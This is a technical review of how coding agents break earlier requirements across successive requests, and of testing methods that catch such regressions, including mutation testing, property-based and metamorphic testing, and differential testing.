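The project has four tests, all for non-members. They check orders of 20 and 80 to the mainland and to an island. All four pass, together they execute every line and branch, and the function meets the latest request. But members on islands now pay 12, although the first request was for members to always ship free. If totals are whole numbers from 0 to 99, the function has 400 possible inputs. The change made for the third request introduced errors on 100 of them, where previously there were none.

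### Eight requests in a row

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, measured how often later requests break earlier behavior. (They are not the Ma and colleagues who wrote *Building to the Test*.) They took 542 short Python problems from two benchmarks and turned each into a conversation of eight requests. The first was the original problem. The next seven were the same for every problem:

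1. Check for invalid inputs.
2. Accept numbers written as text.
3. Add a cache.
4. Add new functionality.
5. Reorganize the function as a class.
6. Add logging or usage statistics.
7. Make the algorithm faster.

Each request told the model to preserve what it had already built. After every answer, the researchers reran the benchmark's original tests, adjusting only how the tests called the code once it had become a class. The score is the share of those tests that passed:

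| Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-32B | DS-R1-Distill-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original problem | 90.2% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 76.1% |
| Input checks | 79.9% | 81.3% | 75.4% | 62.8% | 71.3% | 63.0% |
| Numbers as text | 75.9% | 80.4% | 63.5% | 49.5% | 24.7% | 49.5% |
| Cache | 75.1% | 78.4% | 62.4% | 59.3% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
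| New functionality | 75.1% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 63.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |
| Class | 74.9% | 78.5% | 61.8% | 66.5% | 56.8% | 47.4% |
| Logging or statistics | 74.8% | 78.3% | 58.8% | 59.7% | 49.9% | 47.7% |
| Faster algorithm | 72.4% | 75.8% | 55.0% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 31.6% |

Every model ended below its starting score. All except Llama had their largest loss on one of the two requests about inputs. A common mistake was to add a check that rejected inputs the original problem allowed. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 model both recovered 17 points or more between the third and sixth requests, but their scores then fell again.

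Of the problems where a model initially passed every test, 46% to 82%, depending on the model, had at least one failing test by the end.

The study's scoring covers less than its title suggests, because the tests check only the original problem. A model could remove the input checks while adding the cache and lose no points. A model that kept returning its first answer, changing it only to wrap it in a class when asked, would score perfectly on preservation. The models are also old, and most reference solutions are only one to three lines long, which makes requests for a cache and usage statistics rather artificial.

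### Reminders and a verification gate

Ma and colleagues tried two remedies on the models that finished strongest and weakest, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. The first, a *recap*, put a summary of earlier requests before each new one. The second, a *verification gate*, reran the original tests after each answer. If the score had dropped, the model received its last good version, the number of failed tests and one chance to retry the request.

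| Model and remedy | First score | Final score | Points lost | Problems that ended with a lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, none | 87.6% | 75.8% | 11.8 | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, recap | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, gate | 91.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, both | 90.5% | 87.0% | 3.5 | 13.8% |
| Llama, none | 76.1% | 31.6% | 44.5 | 72.9% |
| Llama, recap | 76.1% | 35.8% | 40.3 | 68.3% |
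| Llama, gate | 76.1% | 47.3% | 28.8 | 54.8% |
| Llama, both | 76.1% | 42.3% | 33.8 | 59.4% |

The recap helped DeepSeek less than the 4.3-point rise in its final score suggests, because that run had started 3.6 points higher by chance, before the recap could have any effect. The gate helped both models much more.

However, the gate used the same tests that produced the score, so they were in effect visible tests. The result shows that rerunning old tests protects the behavior those tests cover. Rerunning them would not have helped the island members, whose rule had no test. The gate also didn't check whether the second attempt fulfilled the new request.

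### Requirements still in the conversation

The models' context included every earlier request and answer. Ma and colleagues therefore conclude that the main problem is a failure to preserve requirements that are still in context, rather than a loss of context. They cite the recap's small effect and their own reading of 384 failures. Excluding 48 failures on the original problem, they attributed 64% to conflicts between new and earlier code, and 24% to requirements that the model had forgotten or only partly recalled.

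Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Someone reading the code can see that a new check rejects a valid input, but can't tell whether the model overlooked the old requirement or tried to meet it and failed. The recap was also a weak test of whether reminding the model helps. In the paper's example, the summary before the fourth request covers the second and third requests but not the original problem, even though the tests check only the original problem. A better experiment would restate and test every requirement.

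*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in existing projects. Each task has two to eight stages, and every requirement is tested again at later stages. Agents kept their code and the conversation from one stage to the next. Across 12 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, agents met a request containing new information on the first try 77.3% of the time, but 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed a later check.

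When a stage failed and the agent received a report of what was wrong, it got everything requested so far working within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. A failure report is a more specific reminder than a recap, so this supports the view that forgetting is not the whole problem. Forgetting may still contribute, since an agent can concentrate on the reported fault and neglect something else. Of the individual repairs that succeeded, 20.9% left another requirement unmet.

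On average, agents completed 51.6% of the tasks when the requirements came in stages and 40.3% when they received all the requirements at the start, so these results don't support making every request at once. The staged agents had more opportunities to work on the code, which may explain the difference.

### Agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents have to build on their own earlier design decisions. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests.

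In one problem, an agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program will have a lot to rewrite.

The benchmark reports three solve rates. The *core* rate counts checkpoints where the program passes the tests of behavior the specification states or shows explicitly. The *isolated* rate requires the program to pass all new tests, including those for errors and less obvious cases. The *strict* rate also requires it to pass every test from earlier checkpoints. The table combines results from the paper with later ones from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, an online leaderboard that covered 34 runs by November 2026.

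| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |

None of the 15 models in the paper solved a whole problem. Newer models have raised the best core rate by about seven points but the best strict rate by less than two.

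The gap between the last two columns is most relevant to drift. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints, but at 26 of those the program failed at least one earlier test. Someone who tested only the latest request would have accepted all 55. The 26 are not necessarily all cases of drift, because the program may never have met the earlier requirement.

Across the models in the paper, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Poor early decisions could explain this, but later checkpoints may also have been harder, and a crash counted as a failure on every remaining checkpoint. To separate these causes, researchers could give some agents well-designed code at a late checkpoint and compare their results with those of the other agents.

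### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They first give each function *f* a mass:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*).

SLOC is the number of lines of source code, and CC is *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the functions' total mass that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, and another with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines. Their masses are 4 × √25 = 20 and 12 × √100 = 120, so erosion is 120 ÷ 140, or about 0.86. Splitting the larger function into several simple ones could reduce erosion to zero.

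*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, with nearly identical blocks of code handling seven options.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in agents' code and 0.34 in the projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19, respectively. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in agents' code, but the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step adds a whole set of features, while a human step runs from one sampled change to the next. The verbosity patterns may also favor people, since the researchers based some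 of them on wasteful code they had seen.

One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another required a written plan. With these prompts, code quality generally started higher but then declined at about the same rate as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over time with the list. The list also reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

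On the later leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's best run has a verbosity of 0.16, which is below the human average, and an erosion of 0.56, which is still well above the human average. Prompting may have contributed to these scores. The leaderboard doesn't label the prompts, but its three GPT-5.4 entries match the three prompts in the paper.

A badly organized program can still follow every rule, so erosion is not itself specification drift. It was also a poor warning of later failures. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was only −0.02, compared with −0.21 for the number of lines. Erosion correlated somewhat more strongly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17), which suggests that messy code makes changes more expensive, but the number of lines was again a much better predictor (0.50).

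### When the user has changed their mind

Code can also stop following an earlier rule because the user no longer wants it. Suppose the shop had two more tests before the third shipping request. One checks that shipping is free on a non-member's island order of 80, and the other checks that it is free on a member's island order of 20. After the agent's change, both fail with the same message, "expected 0, got 12". The first test is out of date because the owner asked for that change, while the second shows a real mistake in the code.

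Comparing the old and new functions on all 400 inputs would show that 150 charges changed, but not that the owner requested only 50 of those changes. A verification gate that required the old tests to pass would push the agent to undo the requested change. An agent with permission to update failing tests might change both tests, and the second would become a fault-enforcing test. Someone has to go back to the requests to work out which rules still apply.

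Written specifications have the same problem. According to Agarwal and colleagues, automated checks can show that the code and the specification disagree, but not which one is wrong.

The experiments above mostly avoid this difficulty by treating earlier tests as permanently valid. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether agents can work out which requests still apply. It described each of five changes from real projects in several ways that led to the same final requirements. One version stated the requirements directly. Others repeated them, spread them over several messages, or included an instruction that a later message replaced or canceled. The agents began work only after seeing all the messages.

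In one task, the program had to report an error if a required password or key was missing. One agent succeeded with the direct version of the task but kept the old behavior when the messages first asked for that behavior and then replaced it. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the four alternative versions.

That figure probably overstates how much reversals confuse agents. Two of the alternatives contained no reversal, and an agent whose results vary from run to run will sometimes fail at least once in four more attempts. The average success rate was almost the same for the direct version (78.8%) and the alternatives (78.7%). If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 60% of the successful cases would have been followed by at least one failure. Some tasks were presumably easier than others, which would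 lower that percentage, but chance could still account for many of the 35.

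## Mutation-based checks at the pace of AI development

When an agent changes a program many times a day, a team needs to know after each change whether its tests would catch a mistake. Mutation analysis partly measures this by planting small faults in the program and counting how many the tests catch. But running every test on every mutant (a version of the program with a planted fault) multiplies the testing time by the number of mutants, and someone then has to look at the mutants that no test caught.

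### The cost of a single change

If a test suite takes *t* minutes and a change has *M* mutants, a full analysis takes *M* × *t* minutes of computing. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, counted the mutants for 5,000 randomly chosen code changes at Google. The last column below adds the computing time for a suite that takes two minutes:

| Mutants created | Median per change | Computing time |
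| --- | --- | --- |
| All that the tool's rules allow | 820 | 27 hours |
| One per line | 77 | 2.6 hours |
| One per line, skipping code that is rarely worth testing | 7 | 14 minutes |

The OpenAI team whose agent wrote an entire product averaged about ten pull requests a day. Testing 820 mutants for each pull request would take more than 11 days of computing for every day of work, while testing seven would take a little over two hours. Splitting the work across many computers would shorten the wait for developers, but the company would still pay for all the computing time.

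Saving people's time is harder. Evaluating a single mutant takes several minutes, and Google's developers initially judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. One such mutant changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect this change, but it would only force the code to keep a number that makes no difference to users.

### Mutants in Google's code review

Google's mutation testing service runs when a developer sends a change for review. It mutates only changed lines that the tests execute, because a mutant in an unexecuted line would always survive and the coverage report already flags those lines. It makes at most one mutant per line and runs only the tests that execute that line. More than a hundred handwritten rules, many based on developers' complaints, exclude code such as logging statements and time limits. The service also checks which kinds of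 mutant survived and proved useful in similar code.

The author and reviewers see some of the surviving mutants as comments beside the code, up to seven for each file in the change. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a better test, and anyone can click "Not useful". By 2021, more than 24,000 developers had used the system. It had created 16.9 million mutants, of which the existing tests killed 87.5%, and had shown 2.1 million to developers.

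As the rules accumulated, the share of mutants that developers considered productive rose from 15% to 89%. These percentages cover only mutants that received a click, about 3% of those shown. If developers tended to ignore the less useful ones, 89% is too high.

Making only one mutant per line can also leave out the important one. Once the online shop's condition for free shipping reads `is_member or total >= 50`, a mutant without `is_member or` would survive and reveal that no test covers members. If the service changes `or` to `and` instead, the test of a non-member's order of 80 kills the mutant, and the reviewer doesn't learn that the test for members is missing. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, by the same four researchers, found that tests usually either kill most of a line's mutants or miss most of them, but this line is an exception.

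### Effects on tests and links to past bugs

That study also compared files in projects that used mutants with files in projects that reported only coverage. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed along with it (a rank correlation of 0.9). With coverage reports, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.24). Mutants in later changes to the same file were less likely to survive, so the added tests caught more than the faults that had prompted them. However, projects chose whether to join, and teams that already cared about testing may have been more likely to join.

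To find out whether mutants could have prevented real bugs, the researchers examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed. For 1,043 of them (70%), a mutant survived the tests on the buggy code but was killed by the tests that accompanied the fix. Such a mutant could have drawn attention to the missing test before the bug did any harm.

It might not have. The researchers generated every mutant their rules allowed in the affected lines, while the live service makes at most one per line. A developer who saw the right mutant would also have needed to write a test with the correct expected result, not one copied from the buggy code.

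The researchers inspected 50 of the other 459 bugs and found that better or additional mutation rules could have represented 27 of them. The remaining 23 had no obvious equivalent, and included configuration errors and mistakes in higher-level specifications. Mutants can show whether tests check that an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm, so a misread request can easily go undetected.

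The Google studies predate coding agents, which can now write tests for surviving mutants, as Sion and April's independent verifier did in its second round. In the original scoring, 213 of the verifier's 220 detections came from tests it had already written from the specification, and the second round added seven. The verifier used a median of 125,900 tokens per run, compared with 67,400 for one that worked only from the specification. The first tests had left few faults to find, so the second round might help more on harder programs.

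### From a privacy concern to a test

Google's mutants come from general rules, but a team may be worried about one kind of mistake in particular. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe ACH, a system that turns a written concern into tests:

1. The system receives a description of the concern. In the published trial, this came from privacy faults that Meta had found during development.
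2. A language model plants similar faults in a piece of code.
3. ACH keeps a mutant only if it compiles and passes the existing tests.
4. The model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original.
5. The model writes a test that must pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
6. An engineer decides whether to add the test to the project.

Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 classes (units of code) from Meta's Android apps and devices. It produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, classified 4,660 of them as different from the original, and generated 571 tests. Nearly half of the tests (277) executed no new lines, so a tool that kept tests only for adding coverage would have discarded them.

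Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Messenger's engineers accepted 90%, though the researchers had screened some of those tests beforehand, and WhatsApp's accepted 56%. Engineers judged only 36% of the tests they rated to be possibly or definitely related to privacy. They often accepted the others for covering new code or an awkward special case. The acceptance rate therefore shows that the tests were useful, but not that ACH usually addressed the concern it was given.

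Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) argues that language models remove the barriers to using mutation testing at scale. The models also created more equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave the same as the original code. A quarter of the 9,095 mutants were textually identical to the original. In others, the model had only added a comment labeling the code as buggy.

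Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand to see how well the model recognized equivalence. Of the mutants that the model called equivalent or gave no clear answer on, 79% were equivalent, but these made up only 47% of all the equivalent mutants. After a simple program removed the added comments and discarded identical code, these figures rose to 95% and 96%. The researchers attribute this to the mutants being easy to judge, not to great skill at comparing programs. The remaining errors waste computing time but not engineers' time, because engineers see only tests that have already killed a mutant.

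ACH protects current behavior against future changes. If an app already leaks private data, a test that forbids the leak fails on the current code, so ACH discards the test.

### Tests that are meant to fail

Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta call this the "Regression Only Trap" in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025). They distinguish *hardening* tests, which pass on the current code and guard it against later mistakes, from *catching* tests, which fail because the current change contains a mistake. A *just-in-time* test is written for a particular change when a developer submits it. Harman and colleagues estimate that a change typically waits about eight hours for its first human review, which leaves plenty of time to generate and run such tests.

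Meta (2026) presents catching tests as a response to the faster pace of development with agents. Each test is written for one change, so nobody has to maintain it afterward.

Meta's version looks for tests that pass before a code change and fail after it. After the shop's third shipping request, both tests of free island shipping from the previous section would qualify.

Only the test of a member's order reveals a mistake. The other test raises a false alarm, because the owner asked for that change. Like any comparison with an earlier version, the method also can't find a mistake that was there from the start.

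*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of generating candidate tests, which pass before a code change and fail after it. One method treats the whole change as a mutant of the old code and prompts a model to write tests that kill it. Another prompts the model to identify what the change is for and what could go wrong. The model then plants those possible mistakes in the old code, writes tests that catch them, and runs the tests on the real change.

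| How the model wrote the tests | Tests | Candidates | Share of changes with a candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the old code, with no target | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
| From mutants of the old code, using ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Treating the change as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
| From the purpose and risks of the change | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

Showing the model the code change made little difference compared with generating tests without a target. Most of the improvement came from asking the model about the change's purpose and risks.

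### False alarms and the work left for people

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the researchers took 41 candidates to the engineers responsible. Eight were real mistakes, and four of those would have caused serious failures. The other 33 were false alarms, a rate of 80%. People had already chosen these 41 as the most promising candidates, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that almost all the unscreened ones were false alarms.

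Many of these failures came from defects in the tests. Models often wrote tests that set up stand-ins for other parts of the system incorrectly, or that required the code to call a function a particular number of times. Rule-based checks now scan for these patterns, and several language models judge whether each failure reveals an unexpected change.

These filters cut the number of candidates people had to review by about 70%. When the models confidently dismissed a candidate, they were right more than 98% of the time, but this means little because dismissing every candidate would also have been right almost every time. The researchers believe the filters discarded no real catches, but they did not measure this.

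Engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes at most. They didn't have to read the test, only answer a short question about the behavior, such as whether an expression that used to be true should now be false. But if agents wrote most of the change, the engineer might not know the intended behavior and would have to go back to the request.

The study targeted changes that Meta considered risky and doesn't report how many faulty changes produced no candidate. The eight catches therefore show that the method can find serious mistakes, but not what share of them it finds.

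### Making mutants more like real bugs

Both ACH and the catching tests depend on a model's ability to invent plausible mistakes. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang and colleagues tried to improve that ability by showing models real bugs from similar code. Their system, SMART, searches 130,000 bug fixes for relevant examples and uses models further trained on mutants that resemble real bugs. In one case, it replaced a count of rows with a count of columns, a mistake that swapping arithmetic signs or changing comparison operators would never produce.

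Wang and colleagues tested SMART on 1,991 real Java bugs. For about 93% of them, tests that revealed the bug also killed a mutant, compared with 58% for an earlier method that used a fixed set of examples. This is a generous measure, because a mutant that crashes at once fails almost every test, including those that reveal the bug. A stricter measure compares the tests that fail on the mutant with those that fail on the bug:

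similarity = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug).

If one test reveals the bug, and the mutant fails that test and three others, the similarity is 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5. SMART's average was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the earlier method. Its mutants behaved more like the real bugs, but there were typically still quite large differences. About a tenth of SMART's mutants did not compile.

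*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a more direct way to find gaps in visible tests. A model receives a correct program and its visible tests, and must write a faulty version that passes them but fails a larger hidden set. If it succeeds, the visible tests miss a detectable fault. However, the method needs a correct program and good hidden tests, which a team with new code usually lacks.

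### A test writer against a mutant writer

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdverTest, a system in which one agent writes tests and another writes mutants. The test writer gets feedback on which mutants survived and writes tests to kill them. The mutant writer then plants new faults in lines that the tests don't execute or where earlier mutants survived. The two agents alternate for a fixed number of turns, and the test writer goes last.

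AdverTest with DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 66.6% of 200 real Java bugs. The best competing tool based on a language model detected 61.4%, and EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests without a language model, detected 44.4%. The five-point lead over the best competitor is less certain than it looks, because the significance test combined results from two models and the gap was much larger with the weaker one. AdverTest cost $0.27 and took about eight minutes per method. At that rate, 1,000 methods would cost $270 and take 135 hours if run one at a time.

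Chang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system, using a weaker model and 50 of the bugs:

| Version | Bugs detected |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 54% |
| Rule-based mutants instead of model-written ones | 46% |
| Coverage reports instead of surviving mutants | 34% |
| No further rounds after the first tests | 26% |

Replacing coverage reports with surviving mutants made a larger difference than having a model write the mutants. The eight-point advantage of model-written mutants over rule-based ones is only four bugs.

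All these detection rates were measured on an easier task than finding bugs in new code. AdverTest and its competitors wrote their tests from the corrected version of each program, and the researchers then ran the tests on the buggy version. In one example, a fix had added a call to `Math.max` to keep a width from becoming negative. The mutant writer removed that call, which recreated the original bug, and the test writer wrote a test to catch it. If the mutant writer had been given only the buggy version, it would have had no call to remove. If the shop gave AdverTest its first shipping function, both agents would treat the charge to members as correct.

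A small Python experiment has the same limitation. AdverTest detected 7 of 12 bugs at first, then 11 after Chang and colleagues added mutants to executed lines that had none. They made the change after noticing the gap while adapting the system to Python, so the result needs confirmation on other bugs.

### Mutants of security checks

A security mutant is a copy of the code with a protection deliberately removed or weakened. If the document service from the section on security flaws were changed to check who owns a file, one mutant would omit that check, and only a test that attempts a forbidden download could kill that mutant.

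General mutation rules can produce some of these faults, since one of Google's rules deletes blocks of statements. ACH targets them more directly by imitating earlier privacy faults, and the same approach could start from a description of a security concern. Chang and colleagues cite research in which model-written mutants often failed the same tests as real vulnerabilities, which suggests that models can imitate security flaws as well as ordinary bugs.

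Sion and April propose using such mutants to decide whether code can be released. Their sample contract limits users to reading their own documents and requires the tests to kill every mutant of the permission checks. For a minor formatting tool, they would accept ordinary example-based tests. The contract is only an illustration, and their experiment did not measure whether using such a contract makes software more secure.

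Even tests that met that requirement could fail to reveal a missing check, such as one on exporting a folder, because there would be no code to mutate.

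## Properties, reference programs and proofs

An ordinary test pairs one input with one expected value, so somebody has to choose the input and work out the value. A missing permission check can survive testing because nobody chose an input that would expose it or worked out what the program should do with that input. Testers can instead check results against a rule that should hold for every input, or against a second program's output for the same input. They can also try to prove that the program obeys a rule for all inputs, including those nobody runs.

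### Rules that cover every input

A *property* is a rule that must hold for every valid input. In *property-based testing*, a tester writes the rule as a short function and describes the inputs it applies to. A tool then generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it searches for a simpler input that also breaks the rule, so that the programmer has less to read.

Here is a property for the online shop's original shipping function, written for Hypothesis, a Python tool:

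```
@given(integers(0, 99))
def test_members_ship_free(total):
    assert shipping(total, True) == 0
```

The first line has Hypothesis generate whole-number order totals from 0 to 99, and the last checks that a member gets free shipping at each generated total. The faulty function breaks this rule at every total below 50. If Hypothesis picked each total with equal probability, a test of ten orders would miss the fault only about once in a thousand runs.

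Some properties can be checked without knowing the expected output. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that drops repeated numbers, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3. The test generates random lists and requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input, including repeats. Any list with a repeated number can expose the fault, and the tester never has to sort a list by hand. Another common property is the round trip, in which saving a document and loading it again must return the original.

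The tester still has to know the rule, and someone who had overlooked free shipping for members would not write this test.

### Relations between runs

A *metamorphic relation* compares the results of several runs, which helps when nobody knows what any single result should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Checking its answer by listing every route soon becomes impractical as the network grows. If 12 towns each have a direct road to all the others, there are 9,864,101 ways to travel between any two of them without visiting a town twice.

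But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from *a* to *b* must equal the shortest distance from *b* to *a*. Writing G for the network and P for the program, the tester runs the program in both directions and checks that

|P(G, *a*, *b*)| = |P(G, *b*, *a*)|,

where the bars mean the length of the route. If the lengths differ, the program is wrong, although the tester doesn't yet know which answer to blame. If they agree, both may still be wrong. A program that treated every road as one kilometer long would give the same length in both directions and pass for every pair of towns.

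Whether testing with relations finds a fault depends on which relations the tester thinks of. In response to the shop's third shipping request, an agent wrote a function that charges members on islands 12, although members always ship free. That rule implies that a member pays the same for island and mainland delivery. The faulty function charges 12 and 0, so this relation exposes the mistake. The rule also implies that becoming a member never raises a customer's charge. The function satisfies this relation on every input, because it charges everyone on an island the same.

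Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied security drift) report that metamorphic testing found new faults in three of seven small programs that testing researchers had been studying for 20 years. Other researchers found more than 100 faults in two popular C compilers, GCC and LLVM, using one simple relation. The relation is that deleting code a program never reaches on a given input must not change the output for that input.

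### An agent that looks for properties

Property-based testing has been available since 2000, but many programmers find it hard to think of good properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave the job to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1, and pointed it at 100 Python packages. For each module, the agent worked through these steps:

1. It read the code and its documentation.
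2. It proposed properties that the code or documentation claimed to have.
3. It wrote the properties as Hypothesis tests and ran them.
4. When a test failed, it decided whether the test or the package was wrong, and rewrote tests that had raised a false alarm.
5. It reported the remaining failures, each with a short program that reproduced the problem.

The agent produced 984 reports from 933 modules. Two researchers rated a sample of 50 and judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs and 16 (32%) worth reporting to a package's developers. The 95% confidence interval for valid bugs is 42% to 70%. The raters often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so deciding what counted as a bug was difficult.

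The sample was also favorable, because it came from the 80% of reports that a model scored highest. If every excluded report was a false alarm, only about 45% of all 984 were valid. Maaz and colleagues estimated the cost at about $10 per valid bug, which covers running the model but not the time people spend sorting valid reports from false alarms. A stricter scoring guide reduced the sorting. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score, 18 were valid, but a team that read only those would leave hundreds of others unread.

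Some of the bugs were in widely used software. A function in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values, but rounding errors sometimes made the results negative. Another package had a function for splitting a dictionary (a table of names and values) into pieces. The agent tested whether the pieces could be put back together and found that they couldn't, because the function kept returning the first piece. Developers accepted patches for both bugs.

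The false alarms often came from wrong assumptions about what the developers had intended. The agent reasonably assumed that `easter()` should return a Sunday, and found years in which it did not. The developers replied that the function was working as intended, because it can use a different calendar, though they agreed that the behavior was confusing. The researchers had picked out only five findings to report, and this was one of them. In another case, the agent expected an object named `LookupDict` to behave like a Python dictionary, but its developer had already said that it was not meant to.

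### What property tests miss

Maaz and colleagues could check the bugs their agent reported but could not count the ones it missed. To measure misses, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug broke a documented rule and got past the library's own tests. An agent received the faulty library and its documentation and wrote tests. It got credit for a bug if at least one test failed with the bug present and passed once the researchers removed it.

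Each model worked under two sets of instructions. The open-ended version asked for a failing test and didn't mention properties. The other told the agent to use Hypothesis, cover the documented behavior broadly and look for certain kinds of property. The table shows the share of bugs that five of the models found:

| Model | Open-ended instructions | Property instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
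| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The jump for Claude Opus 4.8 seems better explained by the request for broad coverage than by the use of properties, though the experiment can't separate the two effects. When asked for a failing test, the model typically found one bug, wrote two tests and stopped. In a further comparison, telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification produced essentially the entire gain, and advice about kinds of property added nothing measurable. The property instructions made Grok's results worse.

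The two approaches failed differently. Jing and colleagues examined samples of missed bugs and found that 59% of the failures under the open-ended instructions came from wrong expected values. Under the property instructions, most came from the inputs. In 31% of cases, the agent told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% it generated values from the wrong range. The equivalent mistake with the shipping function would be to generate members' orders only from 50 to 99, so that the test would always pass even though it checked the right rule.

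Even a correct range may not be enough. If a share *q* of the generated inputs triggers a bug, the chance that 200 independent inputs all miss it is

(1 − *q*)²⁰⁰.

The chance that 200 random inputs all miss a bug is about 13% if one input in a hundred triggers it, and 82% if only one in a thousand does. No model reliably found either of two bugs. One appeared only when a configuration file split the same table into at least three interleaved sections, which random generation rarely produces. The other was easy to trigger, but only by updating a particular data structure with another of the same kind, which agents seldom tried.

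These rates describe bugs that researchers chose because properties could expose them and ordinary random inputs almost never would. The researchers also dropped problems that two of the models had solved completely. The score barely measures false alarms, since a wrong test doesn't lower an agent's score as long as another test finds the bug. Zhong and colleagues point out that a test stricter than the documentation can even earn credit, because the repaired library is the only correct program that has to pass it.

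### Using an old program as the oracle

A team rewriting an existing program can avoid most of the work of inventing rules. In *differential testing*, a tool runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any differences. The old program supplies an expected result for any input the team can generate, including results that nobody could work out by hand or would think to write down. The old program is thus one of the derived oracles described earlier, and the method suits coding agents because they can run the comparison as often as needed.

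The same property prevents the method from detecting the old program's faults. If Q is the old program and P the new one, the comparison checks whether P(*x*) = Q(*x*), not whether either satisfies the specification S. Where Q is wrong, the comparison passes a P that repeats the error and fails a P that corrects it.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large recent rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner, who created Bun, rewrote it in 11 days with about 64 copies of Claude working at a time, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

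Agents translated the program file by file, and separate agents looked for bugs in each change. The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which could run unchanged against the new version because it was written in TypeScript, not Zig. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on six platforms, and he reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

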